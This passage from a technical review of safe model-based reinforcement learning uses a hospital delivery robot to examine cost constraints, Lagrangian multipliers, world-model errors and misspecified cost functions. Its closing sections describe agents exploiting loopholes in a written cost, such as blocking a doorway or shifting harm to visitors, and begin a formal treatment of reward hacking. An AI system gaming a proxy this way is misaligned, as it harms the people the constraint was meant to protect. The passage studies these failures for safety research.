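The model predicts rewards correctly, but its data contained no example of the unsafe event. In imagination, an action is worth its reward minus $\lambda$ times its predicted cost. The safe action is therefore worth 0 and the unsafe one $1 - \lambda \times 0 = 1$, whatever the multiplier. The agent takes the unsafe action, incurs a real cost of 1, and the multiplier rises:

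$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,(1 - 0) = \lambda_k + \eta$$

This repeats forever. With a step size of 0.25, the multiplier reaches 25 after 100 episodes, and the policy has not changed.

With a correct cost head, any multiplier above 1 would make the agent switch to the safe action. If the head predicted a cost of 0.1 for the unsafe action, the multiplier would have to exceed 10, which would take 41 updates. The multiplier can compensate for an underestimated cost as long as the model predicts more cost for the unsafe action than for the safe one. If it predicted 0.5 for both, the agent would again keep choosing the unsafe action, however large the multiplier became.

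Shmueli and Shperberg rescale the cost estimates before they train the policy, so a model that understated every cost by exactly a third would produce the same policy as a perfect one. Uneven errors cause the harm, such as when a model is accurate in open corridors but understates cost at doorways.

The counterexample is harsher than ordinary training because it keeps the cost head fixed. Normally, the first unsafe action would be logged with a cost of 1, and the next round of training should correct the head's prediction. The failure persists if the internal state does not distinguish the two situations, if the loss gives a rare event too little weight, or if a hospital deploys the robot and stops retraining its model. Shmueli and Shperberg saw no multiplier grow without bound in the running tasks with a cost limit of 25, where the cost head was accurate.

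### The margin that would guarantee real safety

A designer might ask for a safety margin instead: how far below the budget must the imagined cost be for the real cost to stay within it? Shmueli and Shperberg first split the gap between real and imagined cost over $H$ imagined steps into its exact parts:

$$J_C - \hat{J}_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(B_c(t) + \gamma\, B_V(t)\big)$$

$B_c(t)$ is the cost head's average error at step $t$. $B_V(t)$ is the average error in the remaining cost that comes from predicting the wrong next state. Errors of opposite sign cancel. If $\epsilon_c$ is an upper limit on the size of the cost head's average error and $\epsilon_P$ one on the average error in the next-state probabilities, the gap is at most

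$$\Delta = \epsilon_c \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \;+\; c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the width of the range of possible costs in one step. If the imagined cost is no higher than $b - \Delta$, the real cost over the same steps is no higher than $b$. The factor $t$ in the second sum reflects the way errors build up, because every earlier step is another chance for the imagined robot to end up somewhere the real one would not be. With the paper's 14 steps and discount factor of 0.99,

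$$\Delta = 13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P$$

Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the second term.

For the hospital robot, a budget of 2 seconds on a 150-second trip allows a discounted cost of about 0.17 over 14 seconds. Even with a perfect cost head and an imagined cost of zero, $\epsilon_P$ would have to be below about 0.002. This means the model's probability for any event in the next second could be wrong by at most 0.2 percentage points on average, which is hard to achieve when predicting pedestrians.

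The result assumes a fixed policy, the same starting states in both runs, and costs within a known range. Each error is an average over the states the real system visits, so mistakes about places the robot never goes don't affect the bound. The bound also holds when the model's internal state omits relevant information, such as a hazard, because the omission counts as a larger error. It covers only the imagined steps. Shmueli and Shperberg show that an estimate ending in the cost critic adds the critic's error at the point where the rollout stops.

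The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice is that the policy stays fixed. Each training update changes the policy, so the robot visits slightly different states, where the errors may be larger than those the engineers measured.

The margin was useless in Shmueli and Shperberg's own experiments. $\Delta$ is larger than any possible gap once $\epsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16, and their estimates of $\epsilon_P$ for each agent were around 0.7. Those are upper estimates, and would be above zero even for a perfect model, because they compare a prediction with a state that the model infers after seeing the next observation. The real $\epsilon_P$ may therefore be much lower, but the logs are not enough to determine whether it is. This is their main argument for setting the multiplier from measured cost, which requires no estimate of the model's error.

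### Sampled models and surcharges for uncertainty

An agent can be more careful where its world model's predictions are least reliable if it has an estimate of the model's uncertainty. LAMBDA, by As and colleagues, gets this estimate from five versions of its world model. Training five large models would take a lot of compute, so LAMBDA tracks how the weights of a single model move during training, fits a bell curve to them and draws five sets of weights from it, each giving a slightly different model. It then runs the current policy in all five and keeps the highest estimate of reward and the highest estimate of cost.

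Suppose the five models predict 1.2, 1.5, 1.1, 2.6 and 1.6 seconds of close passing on a route, and the budget is 2 seconds. An ordinary agent would use the average, 1.6, and accept the route, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 2.6, and rejects it. LAMBDA's optimistic reward estimate leads it to try behaviour that might bring high reward, which produces data about that behaviour. The reward and cost estimates can come from different models, so LAMBDA may plan for a combination of high reward and high cost that none of its models predicts.

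LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison by As and colleagues that met the cost limit on all six Safety Gym tasks. When they averaged the five models instead of using pessimistic cost estimates, the policies were generally less safe and earned less reward, and the agent failed to learn one task. But pessimism did not make training safer. LAMBDA incurred slightly more cost per training step than two Lagrangian methods without a world model, although it needed far fewer steps.

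The method assumes that the real environment lies within the range of models it can sample. In the two-action counterexample, the five models come from one training run on the same data, so they would probably all predict zero cost for the unsafe action, and the highest prediction would also be zero.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a surcharge to the predicted cost instead. Its method, CAP, replaces the cost head's output $\hat{c}$ with

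$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = \hat{c}(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about the action's outcome. The weight $\kappa$ rises when the real cost exceeds the budget and falls when it does not. The paper proves that if the surcharge is large enough to cover the model's error, any policy that meets the budget with the surcharge included also meets it in reality, even during training. In its experiments, CAP committed fewer violations than earlier safe methods and needed less data.

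CAP can escape the counterexample if the model is at least unsure about the unsafe action. If the predicted cost is 0 and the uncertainty is 0.2, the action counts as a cost of 1 once $\kappa$, the weight on uncertainty, reaches 5. Real violations then change the policy because they also raise $\kappa$. If the model is confidently wrong, there is no uncertainty to penalise and the problem returns. The penalty also applies to unfamiliar actions that are safe. If it makes a robot avoid a newly opened corridor, the robot will never collect the data that would show the corridor to be safe.

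### Switching between the planner and the policy

SPOWL limits the damage from a bad rollout by rejecting any planned action that its critics score as worse than the policy's own action on reward or cost. Latyshev and colleagues also give the planner several cost heads and use the highest predicted cost at each step. If no plan matches the policy's average predicted reward and cost, the search falls back on trajectories that the policy generated.

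Suppose the robot's policy would wait for a patient to pass, with an estimated future cost of 0.5, and the planner proposes steering through a gap on the left. If the critic estimates the cost of steering left at 0.8, the robot waits, even if the simulated plan had a predicted cost of zero. The simulated plan depends on a chain of predicted states, while the critic starts from the present state, so the comparison can catch errors that built up along the chain.

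Latyshev and colleagues overstate the policy's independence when they say that uncertainty in the world model doesn't affect its actions. The policy trains on states that the world model predicts, using critics that belong to the same model. If the critics have never learned about a hazard, neither the plan nor the policy's action will account for it. A plan also only has to be as safe as the policy, which isn't safe early in training. SPOWL performs well on reward at a low but usually nonzero cost, which is consistent with a method that removes some of the planner's mistakes but keeps those the planner shares with the policy.

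### A memory of dangerous states

Gao and colleagues correct the cost critic's low estimates with a method called MICE. It stores the unsafe states that the agent's most recent policy ran into, and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. For a new state, MICE finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state and $\xi$ is 0.001. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, and a stored state at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09, so the extra cost is concentrated close to known danger. MICE rescales it and multiplies it by a weight before adding it to the real cost. The weight grows when the critic's estimates are below the cost measured on sampled trajectories, shrinks when they are above it, and fades as training goes on.

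On four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, MICE reduced violations, kept reward similar to that of other methods, and brought its critic's error close to zero. To test whether any added caution would be enough, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3, which suggests that where MICE adds the cost matters more than how much it adds.

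MICE adds computing time, which rises with the number of neighbours, and it needs unsafe experience. Its memory can't contain a danger that the agent has never met, although Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing recordings where unsafe data are too expensive to collect. They tested MICE on agents without a world model. In imagined rollouts, MICE would need predicted states that resemble the stored ones, and a model that no longer represents the patient behind the trolley would not produce such a state.

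### Steering the model towards bad outcomes

Random rollouts may miss a danger even when the world model can generate it. If a patient steps backwards into the robot's path in 1% of the model's possible futures, 20 random rollouts will miss this 82% of the time. In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) search for such futures directly. Their models generate video by starting from an image of random noise and removing the noise step by step. The starting noise determines the whole video, so they search for starting noise that produces a bad future.

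An engineer describes the event in words, such as "a collision occurs". A second model takes this description and the generated video, and outputs probabilities for "yes" and "no" on whether the video shows the event. StressDream then adjusts the noise to make "yes" more likely. Since the noise can consist of a million numbers, careless adjustment soon produces videos that make no physical sense. Three further terms keep the noise statistically similar to the noise the world model was trained on. The robot can then choose the action whose worst plausible future is least bad.

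With this search, the evaluation detected 94% of failures and other serious outcomes, up from 54%. When Seo and colleagues used the results to steer a robot policy away from risky actions, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%. The detection figure doesn't count false alarms, which matter because a robot that expects a collision from every action will stand still. The search is also slow for a robot that has to react quickly, since each adjustment requires generating and judging a new video.

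False alarms are likely if the model hallucinates, meaning it generates futures the real environment would not produce. Seo and colleagues tested for this with a small simulated car that reverses its steering at random, so they knew which crashes were possible. They report that the search produced failures only where they could happen. The model in this test had about 1,000 noise numbers and predicted one step at a time, so the result is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

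In the large models, plausibility depends on the model's own probabilities, so StressDream can expose a danger the model treats as unlikely, but not one to which it assigns zero probability. A hallucination can also hide a danger. For example, if a patient disappears from the video as she passes behind a trolley, the search would start from a future in which there is nobody to hit.

### Checks on a trained robot

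To check the predictions most directly, engineers can start the model from recorded moments on many trips, let it predict the next 14 seconds under the current policy, and compare the predicted cost with the robot's real cost over the same seconds. Shmueli and Shperberg had to spread each episode's cost evenly over its steps, which hides bursts of cost. A hospital with complete logs can use the real cost of those seconds instead. It should also break the results down by place and situation, because overestimates in empty corridors can cancel underestimates at doorways. Engineers should separately compare the critic's estimates with the cost of whole trips, as in Gao and colleagues' test.

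A cost head can have high average accuracy and still miss rare events. Suppose the robot passes close to a patient in 40 of 10,000 recorded seconds, and the model predicts 10 of them with no false alarms. It is right 99.7% of the time, but its recall, the share of costly events it predicted, is 25%. Shmueli and Shperberg note that their StarCraft results still lack a recall measurement. Engineers should measure recall on trips driven by the current policy, because old data may not include the places where the robot now takes risks. They should also test predictions made several seconds ahead, because the StarCraft cost head was accurate on real states but the imagined states were too safe. Recall covers only events to which the written cost function assigns a cost.

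The multiplier gives a third signal. For a multiplier that follows measured cost, Shmueli and Shperberg prove that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(C_k - b\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

where $C_k$ is the real cost of episode $k$. If the multiplier levels off, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the average cost ends up within the budget. In the two-action counterexample, the multiplier rises by $\eta$ every episode and both sides stay at 1. A steady climb while the real cost stays the same is therefore a warning that the model may see no difference between safe and unsafe actions. The climb alone proves little when the budget is zero, because the multiplier then has no way to fall.

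A multiplier that rises too slowly can look much the same as a model that misses costs, and engineers can tell the two apart by fixing the multiplier by hand. In the running task with a cost limit of 5, Shmueli and Shperberg's learned multiplier ended with a cost of 18.2. With the multiplier fixed at 1, two sets of runs ended at 0.6 and 2.4 with about the same reward, and with it fixed at 0 they ended at 474 and 400. The model had therefore learned enough about cost, but the multiplier had been rising too slowly. If the real cost had stayed high at every multiplier setting, the fault would probably have been in the model, and the remedy would have been more data on the missed events or an internal state that retains them.

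## Choosing the cost function, the budget and the kind of limit

The checks in the previous section test the robot against a constraint that someone has already written. The cost in that constraint can measure the wrong thing, but even a designer who knows exactly which harm to prevent has to decide how finely to grade the cost, how many budgets to set and how large to make them, what period they cover, whether later costs count for less, and which statistic of the total cost to limit.

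### A yes/no cost or a graded one

The hospital robot's cost of 1 for each second within a metre of a patient is easy to understand. But a second at 10 centimetres adds the same cost as a second at 90, so the robot doesn't lower its cost by moving farther away if it stays within the metre.

A graded cost such as $\max(0, 1-d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres, falls with every extra centimetre of distance, up to one metre. Under this function, ten seconds at 90 centimetres add the same total cost as one second of contact. A designer who finds that absurd has to decide how much worse contact is and use a steeper curve.

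In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) attribute violations at a budget of zero to yes/no costs. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. With a budget of 0.5, both methods brought the average cost down to 0.5, but with a budget of zero, both still committed violations after training had converged. With budgets below zero, PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at zero, while CPO stopped violating at −1 but lost much of its reward.

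They then tried costs that apply before the robot enters a hazard. One added a cost for every step towards the nearest hazard. With it, CPO stopped violating the constraint but did the task badly, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a good reward. Another version also subtracted cost for moving away, and neither method reached zero violations. The subtractions offset the additions, so the undiscounted total is the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever path the robot took.

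AutoCost replaces this trial and error with an evolutionary search for an extra cost to add to the original one:

1. Generate 50 random cost functions. Each is a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that reads the robot's hazard sensors and never outputs a negative cost.
2. Train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each function, and measure their violations by the original cost.
3. Keep the five functions with the fewest violations. If more than five reach zero, keep those with the highest reward.
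4. Add noise to their parameters or rescale them to produce the next generation, and repeat.

Each generation of the search requires 100 training runs. He et al. ran the search with the Point robot among hazards, then reused the winning cost function in other settings with a budget of zero. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reached zero violations when the task changed to pushing a box, when pillars replaced the hazards, and when the Car replaced the Point robot. Only PPO-Lagrangian did so with the four-legged Doggo, because CPO never learned the task. Reward was lower than with the original cost alone.

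The winning cost function penalizes positions just outside a hazard, so the search had found a safety margin. A hand-written margin also eliminated violations once it was wide enough, but it reduced reward more.

These results are stronger evidence for margins than against yes/no costs. The appendix to *AutoCost* gives the original hazard cost as the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre, so that cost was already graded inside the hazard. Only the pillars had a yes/no cost. Both costs are zero until the violation happens, which is a more likely cause of the trouble than the yes/no form. In Huang and colleagues' Car-Racing experiments, SafeDreamer almost eliminated skidding with a yes/no cost. A world model that predicts a skid several steps ahead may partly substitute for a margin.

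In AutoCost, the agents became safe and the original cost fell to zero, but the combined cost never fell to its budget of zero. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier does not fall while the cost stays above the budget, so it no longer measures how much reward a looser budget would add.

### One budget or several

The CMDP in SafeDreamer allows any number of cost functions, each with its own budget, although Huang and colleagues then work with only one. With several, each cost has its own multiplier:

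$$L = J_R - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_{C_i} - b_i\big)$$

Suppose the hospital accepts 3 seconds of close passing per trip and one collision per 1,000 trips. If the designer adds the seconds and the collisions into one cost with a budget of 3 per trip, the robot may collide three times on every trip. Counting each collision as 3,000 seconds prevents this, but the robot can still trade collisions for time close to patients. A robot that never collides may spend 3 seconds per trip close to patients, while one that collides once in 2,000 trips uses half the budget on collisions and may spend only 1.5.

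Separate budgets rule out such trades. In a world model, each budget needs its own cost head, cost critic and multiplier, and the collision head would have very few examples to learn from.

### How large the budget should be

If the budget is zero, which seems right for collisions, false costs from the cost head can block every plan, and the multiplier can only rise. The usual limit of 25 on these benchmarks is a convention, so it offers little guidance. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) set its Safety Gym budget at the average cost of an agent trained without any constraint. This suited an experiment on how much the cost of single episodes varies around an acceptable average, but it doesn't show how much harm is acceptable in a hospital.

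Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta SAC-Lag* that Lagrangian methods converge to poor policies unless engineers tune the budget carefully, which is impractical to do repeatedly on a real robot. Their method adjusts the budget during training. A critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, and the budget is the highest probability allowed. Each round updates the multiplier, then the policy, then the budget. To update the budget, the algorithm calculates how a slightly different budget would have changed the new policy through its effect on the multiplier. It then moves the budget in the direction that lowers the policy's reward minus its cost weighted by the multiplier. Honari and colleagues justify this by saying that the budget should reflect the policy's worst case.

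They compared it with the same algorithm using a fixed, hand-tuned budget on five simulated tasks, in which an episode ends at the first violation:

| Task | Reward: fixed | Reward: automatic | Violations: fixed | Violations: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking with a speed limit | 956 | 813 | 42% | 49% |
| Closing a drawer | 2.2 | 63.1 | 69% | 20% |
| Driving in a circle between walls | 11.7 | 13.8 | 10% | 31% |
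| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 7.5 | 66% | 0.4% |
| Turning an egg | 128.7 | 115.4 | 21% | 11% |

Automatic adjustment reduced violations on three tasks and increased them on two. In the driving task, it gained some reward, but the violation rate tripled. It still depends on hand-tuning, because Honari and colleagues took the multiplier's starting values, between 10 and 1,000, from the tuned baseline.

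They also trained a real robot arm to pour coffee, counting any spill or collision as a violation. For comparison, they trained other versions in simulation and then ran them on the same arm. The spill constraint produced smoother movements than a reward that penalised acceleration, but the arm succeeded less often.

The update uses only estimates of reward and cost, so it has no information about how much harm a ward would accept. It could reasonably tune an internal threshold, such as the allowance for false costs in SafeDreamer's planner, but not the budget that protects patients. Later sections consider who may set that budget.

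### The period and the discount

A budget of 3 seconds of close passing per trip allows it for 5% of a one-minute trip but only 1% of a five-minute one. A budget per minute of driving would allow the same percentage for both, but the robot could then increase its allowance by spending extra time in empty corridors. A per-trip budget also doesn't limit one patient's total exposure over a day. If the robot makes 40 trips a day past the same bed, the patient in it may experience up to 120 seconds of close passing.

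A designer can also limit cost at every step. This prevents the robot from using most of its budget in one short stretch, but a Lagrangian method would need a multiplier for each step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a version whose threshold changes over time, which suits a vehicle whose speed limit changes along the road.

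Discounting implicitly shortens the period that the budget covers. With SafeDreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a cost at step 500 is weighted by $0.997^{500}$, or about 0.22, and one at step 1,000 by 0.05. Four close passes at step 500 therefore add less to the discounted total than one at the start. If cost arrives evenly over 1,000 steps, a discounted total of 25 corresponds to about 79 undiscounted units. The weights also depend on how steps are counted. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so if the discount applies once per decision, simulator step 500 is decision 125 and has a weight of 0.69.

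Honari and colleagues discount their safety estimate by 0.6 per step, so a spill five steps ahead counts 0.08 times as much as one now. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, discount costs in financial problems but not in their safety limit, because a future threat is often as important as a present one. The same reasoning applies to patients, for whom an injury at the end of a trip is as bad as one at the start. If an algorithm needs a discount to train its critic, engineers should still check the undiscounted total against the budget.

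### Five kinds of limit

Let $C = \sum_t \gamma^t c_t$ be the total cost of one episode, which varies from episode to episode, and $F$ a set of states that count as failures. The main kinds of limit are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected cost:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le b \\
\text{chance constraint:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > b) \le \delta \\
\text{tail risk (CVaR):}\quad & \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big]\Big\} \le b \\
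\text{almost-sure limit:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C \le b) = 1 \\
\text{failure set:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) with $\alpha = 0.95$ is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, and the best $\nu$ is the cost at which that worst 5% begins.

The choice matters because two robots can both average a cost of 2 per episode and behave very differently. A steady robot incurs 2 in every episode, while an erratic one incurs 100 in 2 episodes out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

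| Limit | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 2 | 2: passes | 2: passes |
| At most 5% of episodes above 2 | 0%: passes | 2%: passes |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 2 | 2: passes | 40: fails |
| Every episode at most 2 | 2: passes | 100: fails |
| No costly state, ever | fails | fails |

The figure of 40 is the average cost of the worst five episodes in 100, two with a cost of 100 and three with none. The chance constraint doesn't reflect the difference because it depends only on how many episodes exceed the limit, not on how far they exceed it. A CVaR limit of $b$ is stricter than both lines above it because it guarantees that the average cost is at most $b$ and that at most 5% of episodes exceed $b$.

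Huang and colleagues measure final cost over ten episodes. A test of that length would miss both of the erratic robot's disasters 82% of the time, and the erratic robot would then appear safer than the steady one.

Stricter limits reduce the reward. In the first two-route example, with its budget of 3 seconds, the short route earns 10 with 5 seconds of close passing, and the long one earns 6 with 1 second. An expected-cost limit permits the coin toss between them, for an average reward of 8. A 5% chance constraint allows the short route on 5% of trips, for an average reward of 6.2, and a CVaR limit allows it on 2.5%, for an average of 6.1. The almost-sure limit forbids the short route, so the reward is 6. If every second of close passing counts as a failure, neither route is allowed and the robot can't deliver anything.

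### Which limits fit a Lagrangian on imagined rollouts

The expected-cost limit fits best because expected cost adds up step by step, as reward does. Wachi and colleagues give this similarity as a reason for the limit's popularity. However, the limit ignores how much cost varies between episodes, so a cost critic that learned the average perfectly would give the steady and erratic robots the same value, 2.

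A chance constraint doesn't add up in this way, because a second close pass in the same trip doesn't make the trip any more of a violation. Wachi and colleagues report that most researchers approximate it. For a set of unsafe states, one approximation uses the fact that

$$\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t \in F)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected cost that counts unsafe steps, so keeping it below $\delta$ also satisfies the chance constraint. This can be far too cautious. If the robot stays unsafe for ten steps whenever it makes a mistake, a limit of 0.01 on the expected count allows mistakes on only 0.1% of trips.

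CVaR does have a Lagrangian. Chow and colleagues train the policy, the multiplier and $\nu$ together. With reward to maximise, the expression is

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\nu + \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big] - b\Big)$$

The agent's state must include the cost accumulated so far on the trip, because that total determines whether one more second at close range matters. A 15-step rollout rarely contains a whole trip, and the critic would have to predict the excess over $\nu$ instead of the average cost. CVaR also needs much more data, because with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\nu$ at the right value, about 19 of every 20 episodes contribute nothing to the expectation. Chow and colleagues prove only that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, and they tested the algorithms on a stopping problem and on choosing advertisements.

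*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to a quantity measured at each step, such as speed, instead of to the episode's total. The penalty then goes into each step's reward, which suits short rollouts. But limiting the worst 5% of seconds is different from limiting the worst 5% of trips, because a robot could meet the first limit while concentrating its worst seconds in a few trips.

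### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues enforce the almost-sure limit without a multiplier. Their method, Sauté RL, adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the agent's state and changes the reward once the budget runs out:

$$z_0 = b, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the hospital robot has a budget of 3 seconds and uses 2 of them near the lift, $z$ falls to 1 and the policy can choose a wider path for the rest of the trip. If the robot has made no close passes so far, it can make one. The constraint is now part of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which any standard algorithm can solve. In theory, an infinite penalty $n$ gives a policy that never exceeds the budget, if one exists.

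Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each policy on 100 episodes. In a double-pendulum task, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the average limit by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so many individual episodes broke the budget. Sauté RL did best. On the same task, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, probably for numerical reasons. In Safety Gym, a few of Sauté RL's episodes still exceeded the budget, and in some others it gave up reward to stay safe. A CVaR limit on the worst episodes failed on one robot-arm task and left many violations elsewhere.

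Because the budget is an input, one policy can work with several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random budgets between 5 and 100, and it kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60. A ward manager could therefore tighten the limit without having the robot retrained.

Sauté RL also worked with two methods that use learned models, though with some loss of reward, but the paper left combining it with Dreamer to future work. In a Dreamer-style agent, the cost head would have to update the remaining budget $z$ during imagined rollouts. If it missed a close pass, the imagined robot would have more budget left than the real one. Once $z$ reached zero, even a tiny false cost would trigger the full penalty. Sauté RL also doesn't prevent violations during training. Each extra constraint adds another number to the state, which can increase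 the amount of data needed.

### Never entering a failure set

The strictest limit, the failure-set limit, is equivalent to an expected-cost limit of zero, as He and colleagues point out. If cost is never negative and its average is zero, no episode that can occur has any cost. A designer can therefore write it as a Lagrangian, with the drawbacks of a zero budget described above.

The usual alternative is a safeguard that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. He and colleagues note that these safeguards generally need a model of the robot's movement or prior knowledge of what is unsafe. A world model can supply the predictions, but the safeguard must also identify which predicted states are failures. Wang and colleagues observe that models built around objects and spatial layout represent geometry more explicitly than a compressed internal state does, though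 they can miss rare or hidden objects. A safeguard that relies on a learned model excludes only the failures that the model can predict, so a hospital would still want a stop triggered directly by a distance sensor to prevent collisions.

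## How a wrongly written constraint fails, and how to find the fault

Even the right kind of limit protects nobody if the cost function counts the wrong things. The hospital robot's cost is 1 for each second in which it moves within a metre of a patient. Some events on the ward fit that rule badly:

| Event | Written cost | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Brushes past a visitor | 0 | omission |
| Passes a patient on crutches at full speed, 1.1 metres away | 0 | poor proxy |
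| Creeps past a patient who has waved it through | 1 per second | poor proxy |
| Parks in a doorway and traps a patient in her room | 0 | loophole |
| Knocks a patient over in one second | 1 | unequal harms counted alike |

An omission can be deliberate. In Safety Gym's easier Goal tasks, Ray and colleagues put a vase near the robot but assign no cost to hitting it, and they treat a pillar in the easier Push tasks the same way. An agent with zero cost on these tasks may have hit the vase or pillar in every episode. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but anyone who reads the score needs to know that it leaves them out.

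A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the harm. Distance, for example, is a fair proxy for danger at walking pace but a poor one at full speed.

The loophole comes from the word "moves", which keeps the robot from incurring a cost when a patient walks up to it while it is parked. But the exemption also lets the robot block a doorway without incurring a cost. It can drive into the doorway, stop before the patient comes within a metre, and let her come to it.

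Benchmarks often count unequal harms equally. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the hazards into one cost, which is 1 for any unsafe interaction. Huang and colleagues' driving test in MetaDrive likewise assigns a cost of 1 whether the car hits something or leaves the road. Their car's average cost of 2.2 could mean two steps with a wheel over the edge or two steps in contact with another vehicle. Ray and colleagues' cost also stays at 1 when several things go wrong at once, so a robot already inside a hazard can hit a vase without increasing the cost.

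Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that different kinds of consequence need not share a single cost. They want the system to distinguish physical harm, social effects and operational problems such as deadlock when it chooses an action. Under this scheme, the blocked doorway would at least count as a consequence. Their framework is conceptual, so it doesn't settle how a designer should weigh one kind of consequence against another.

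### A multiplier that never moves

In Shmueli and Shperberg's two-action counterexample, the model predicts no cost for an unsafe action, but the real cost stays high and the multiplier climbs, so there is at least a warning. In a variation that is not in their paper and rests on reasoning alone, the model is right but the written cost is wrong.

| Action | Reward | Harm to people | Written cost in reality | Written cost in imagination |
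|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of zero, the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(0 - 0)\big) = \lambda_k$$

The unsafe action is worth 1 at every value of the multiplier, so the agent always takes it. The logged cost is zero, so the multiplier stays at its starting value. In the original case, retraining on the logged violation would normally correct the cost head. Here, every new record gives the unsafe action a cost of zero, so retraining reinforces the error.

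The checks on a trained robot also show nothing wrong. Predicted and real cost match exactly, the cost head misses no costly events because the log contains none, and the multiplier is steady, but a perfect world model would give the same readings.

With several routes, a constraint can even increase the harm that it omits. Suppose the robot can choose between three routes, with a budget of 2 seconds near patients per trip on average and no cost for time near visitors:

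| Route | Reward | Seconds near patients | Seconds near visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the day room | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Through the visitors' café | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Through the basement | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the robot always drives past the day room and spends 5 seconds per trip near people. With the constraint, its best policy is to drive past the day room on 40% of trips and through the café on the rest. It averages 2 seconds per trip near patients and 4.8 near visitors. The written cost falls by 60%, but total time near people rises by 36%.

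The multiplier gives a weak clue to the fault. It settles at 0.2, where $10 - 5\lambda = 9$. If the cost function had included visitors, the robot would have used the basement instead of the café, and the multiplier would have settled at 1.2. A surprisingly low multiplier can therefore mean that the agent has moved the harm somewhere the cost function doesn't cover. But it can also mean that the agent can act safely with little loss of reward, and the multiplier alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

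### Why better prediction does not help

Wang and colleagues distinguish an omitted hazard, which is missing from the reward, cost and constraint, from an underestimated cost, where the hazard is included but the model predicts it to be too small. More data may correct an underestimate, but someone has to rewrite the cost function to fix an omission. They also treat the wrong kind of limit as a specification fault, such as a limit on the average when people wanted one that applied to every trip.

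The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 163 works, but its discussion of omitted hazards relies on three studies, including SafeDreamer and CAP. Each study measures safety by the costs its own designers specified, and Wang and colleagues point out that none shows that those costs cover every hazard in deployment. The survey therefore supports the distinction between satisfying the specified costs and avoiding every hazard, but it doesn't estimate how often specified costs omit a hazard.

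Wang and colleagues add that a wrong cost stays wrong even if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often events occur. Ma and colleagues point out that if the model's internal state has lost information about a hazard, better calibration cannot restore it, and a risk score computed afterwards cannot reliably reconstruct it.

An omission in the cost function can cause this second problem. A world model that never had to predict a cost for visitors may represent them poorly, so if the hospital later adds visitors to the rule, engineers may have to retrain it too. SafeDreamer's world model also learns to reconstruct camera images, which offers some protection because the reconstruction doesn't depend on the cost function.

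### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy in place of a true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy $J_1$ and lowers the true reward $J_2$.

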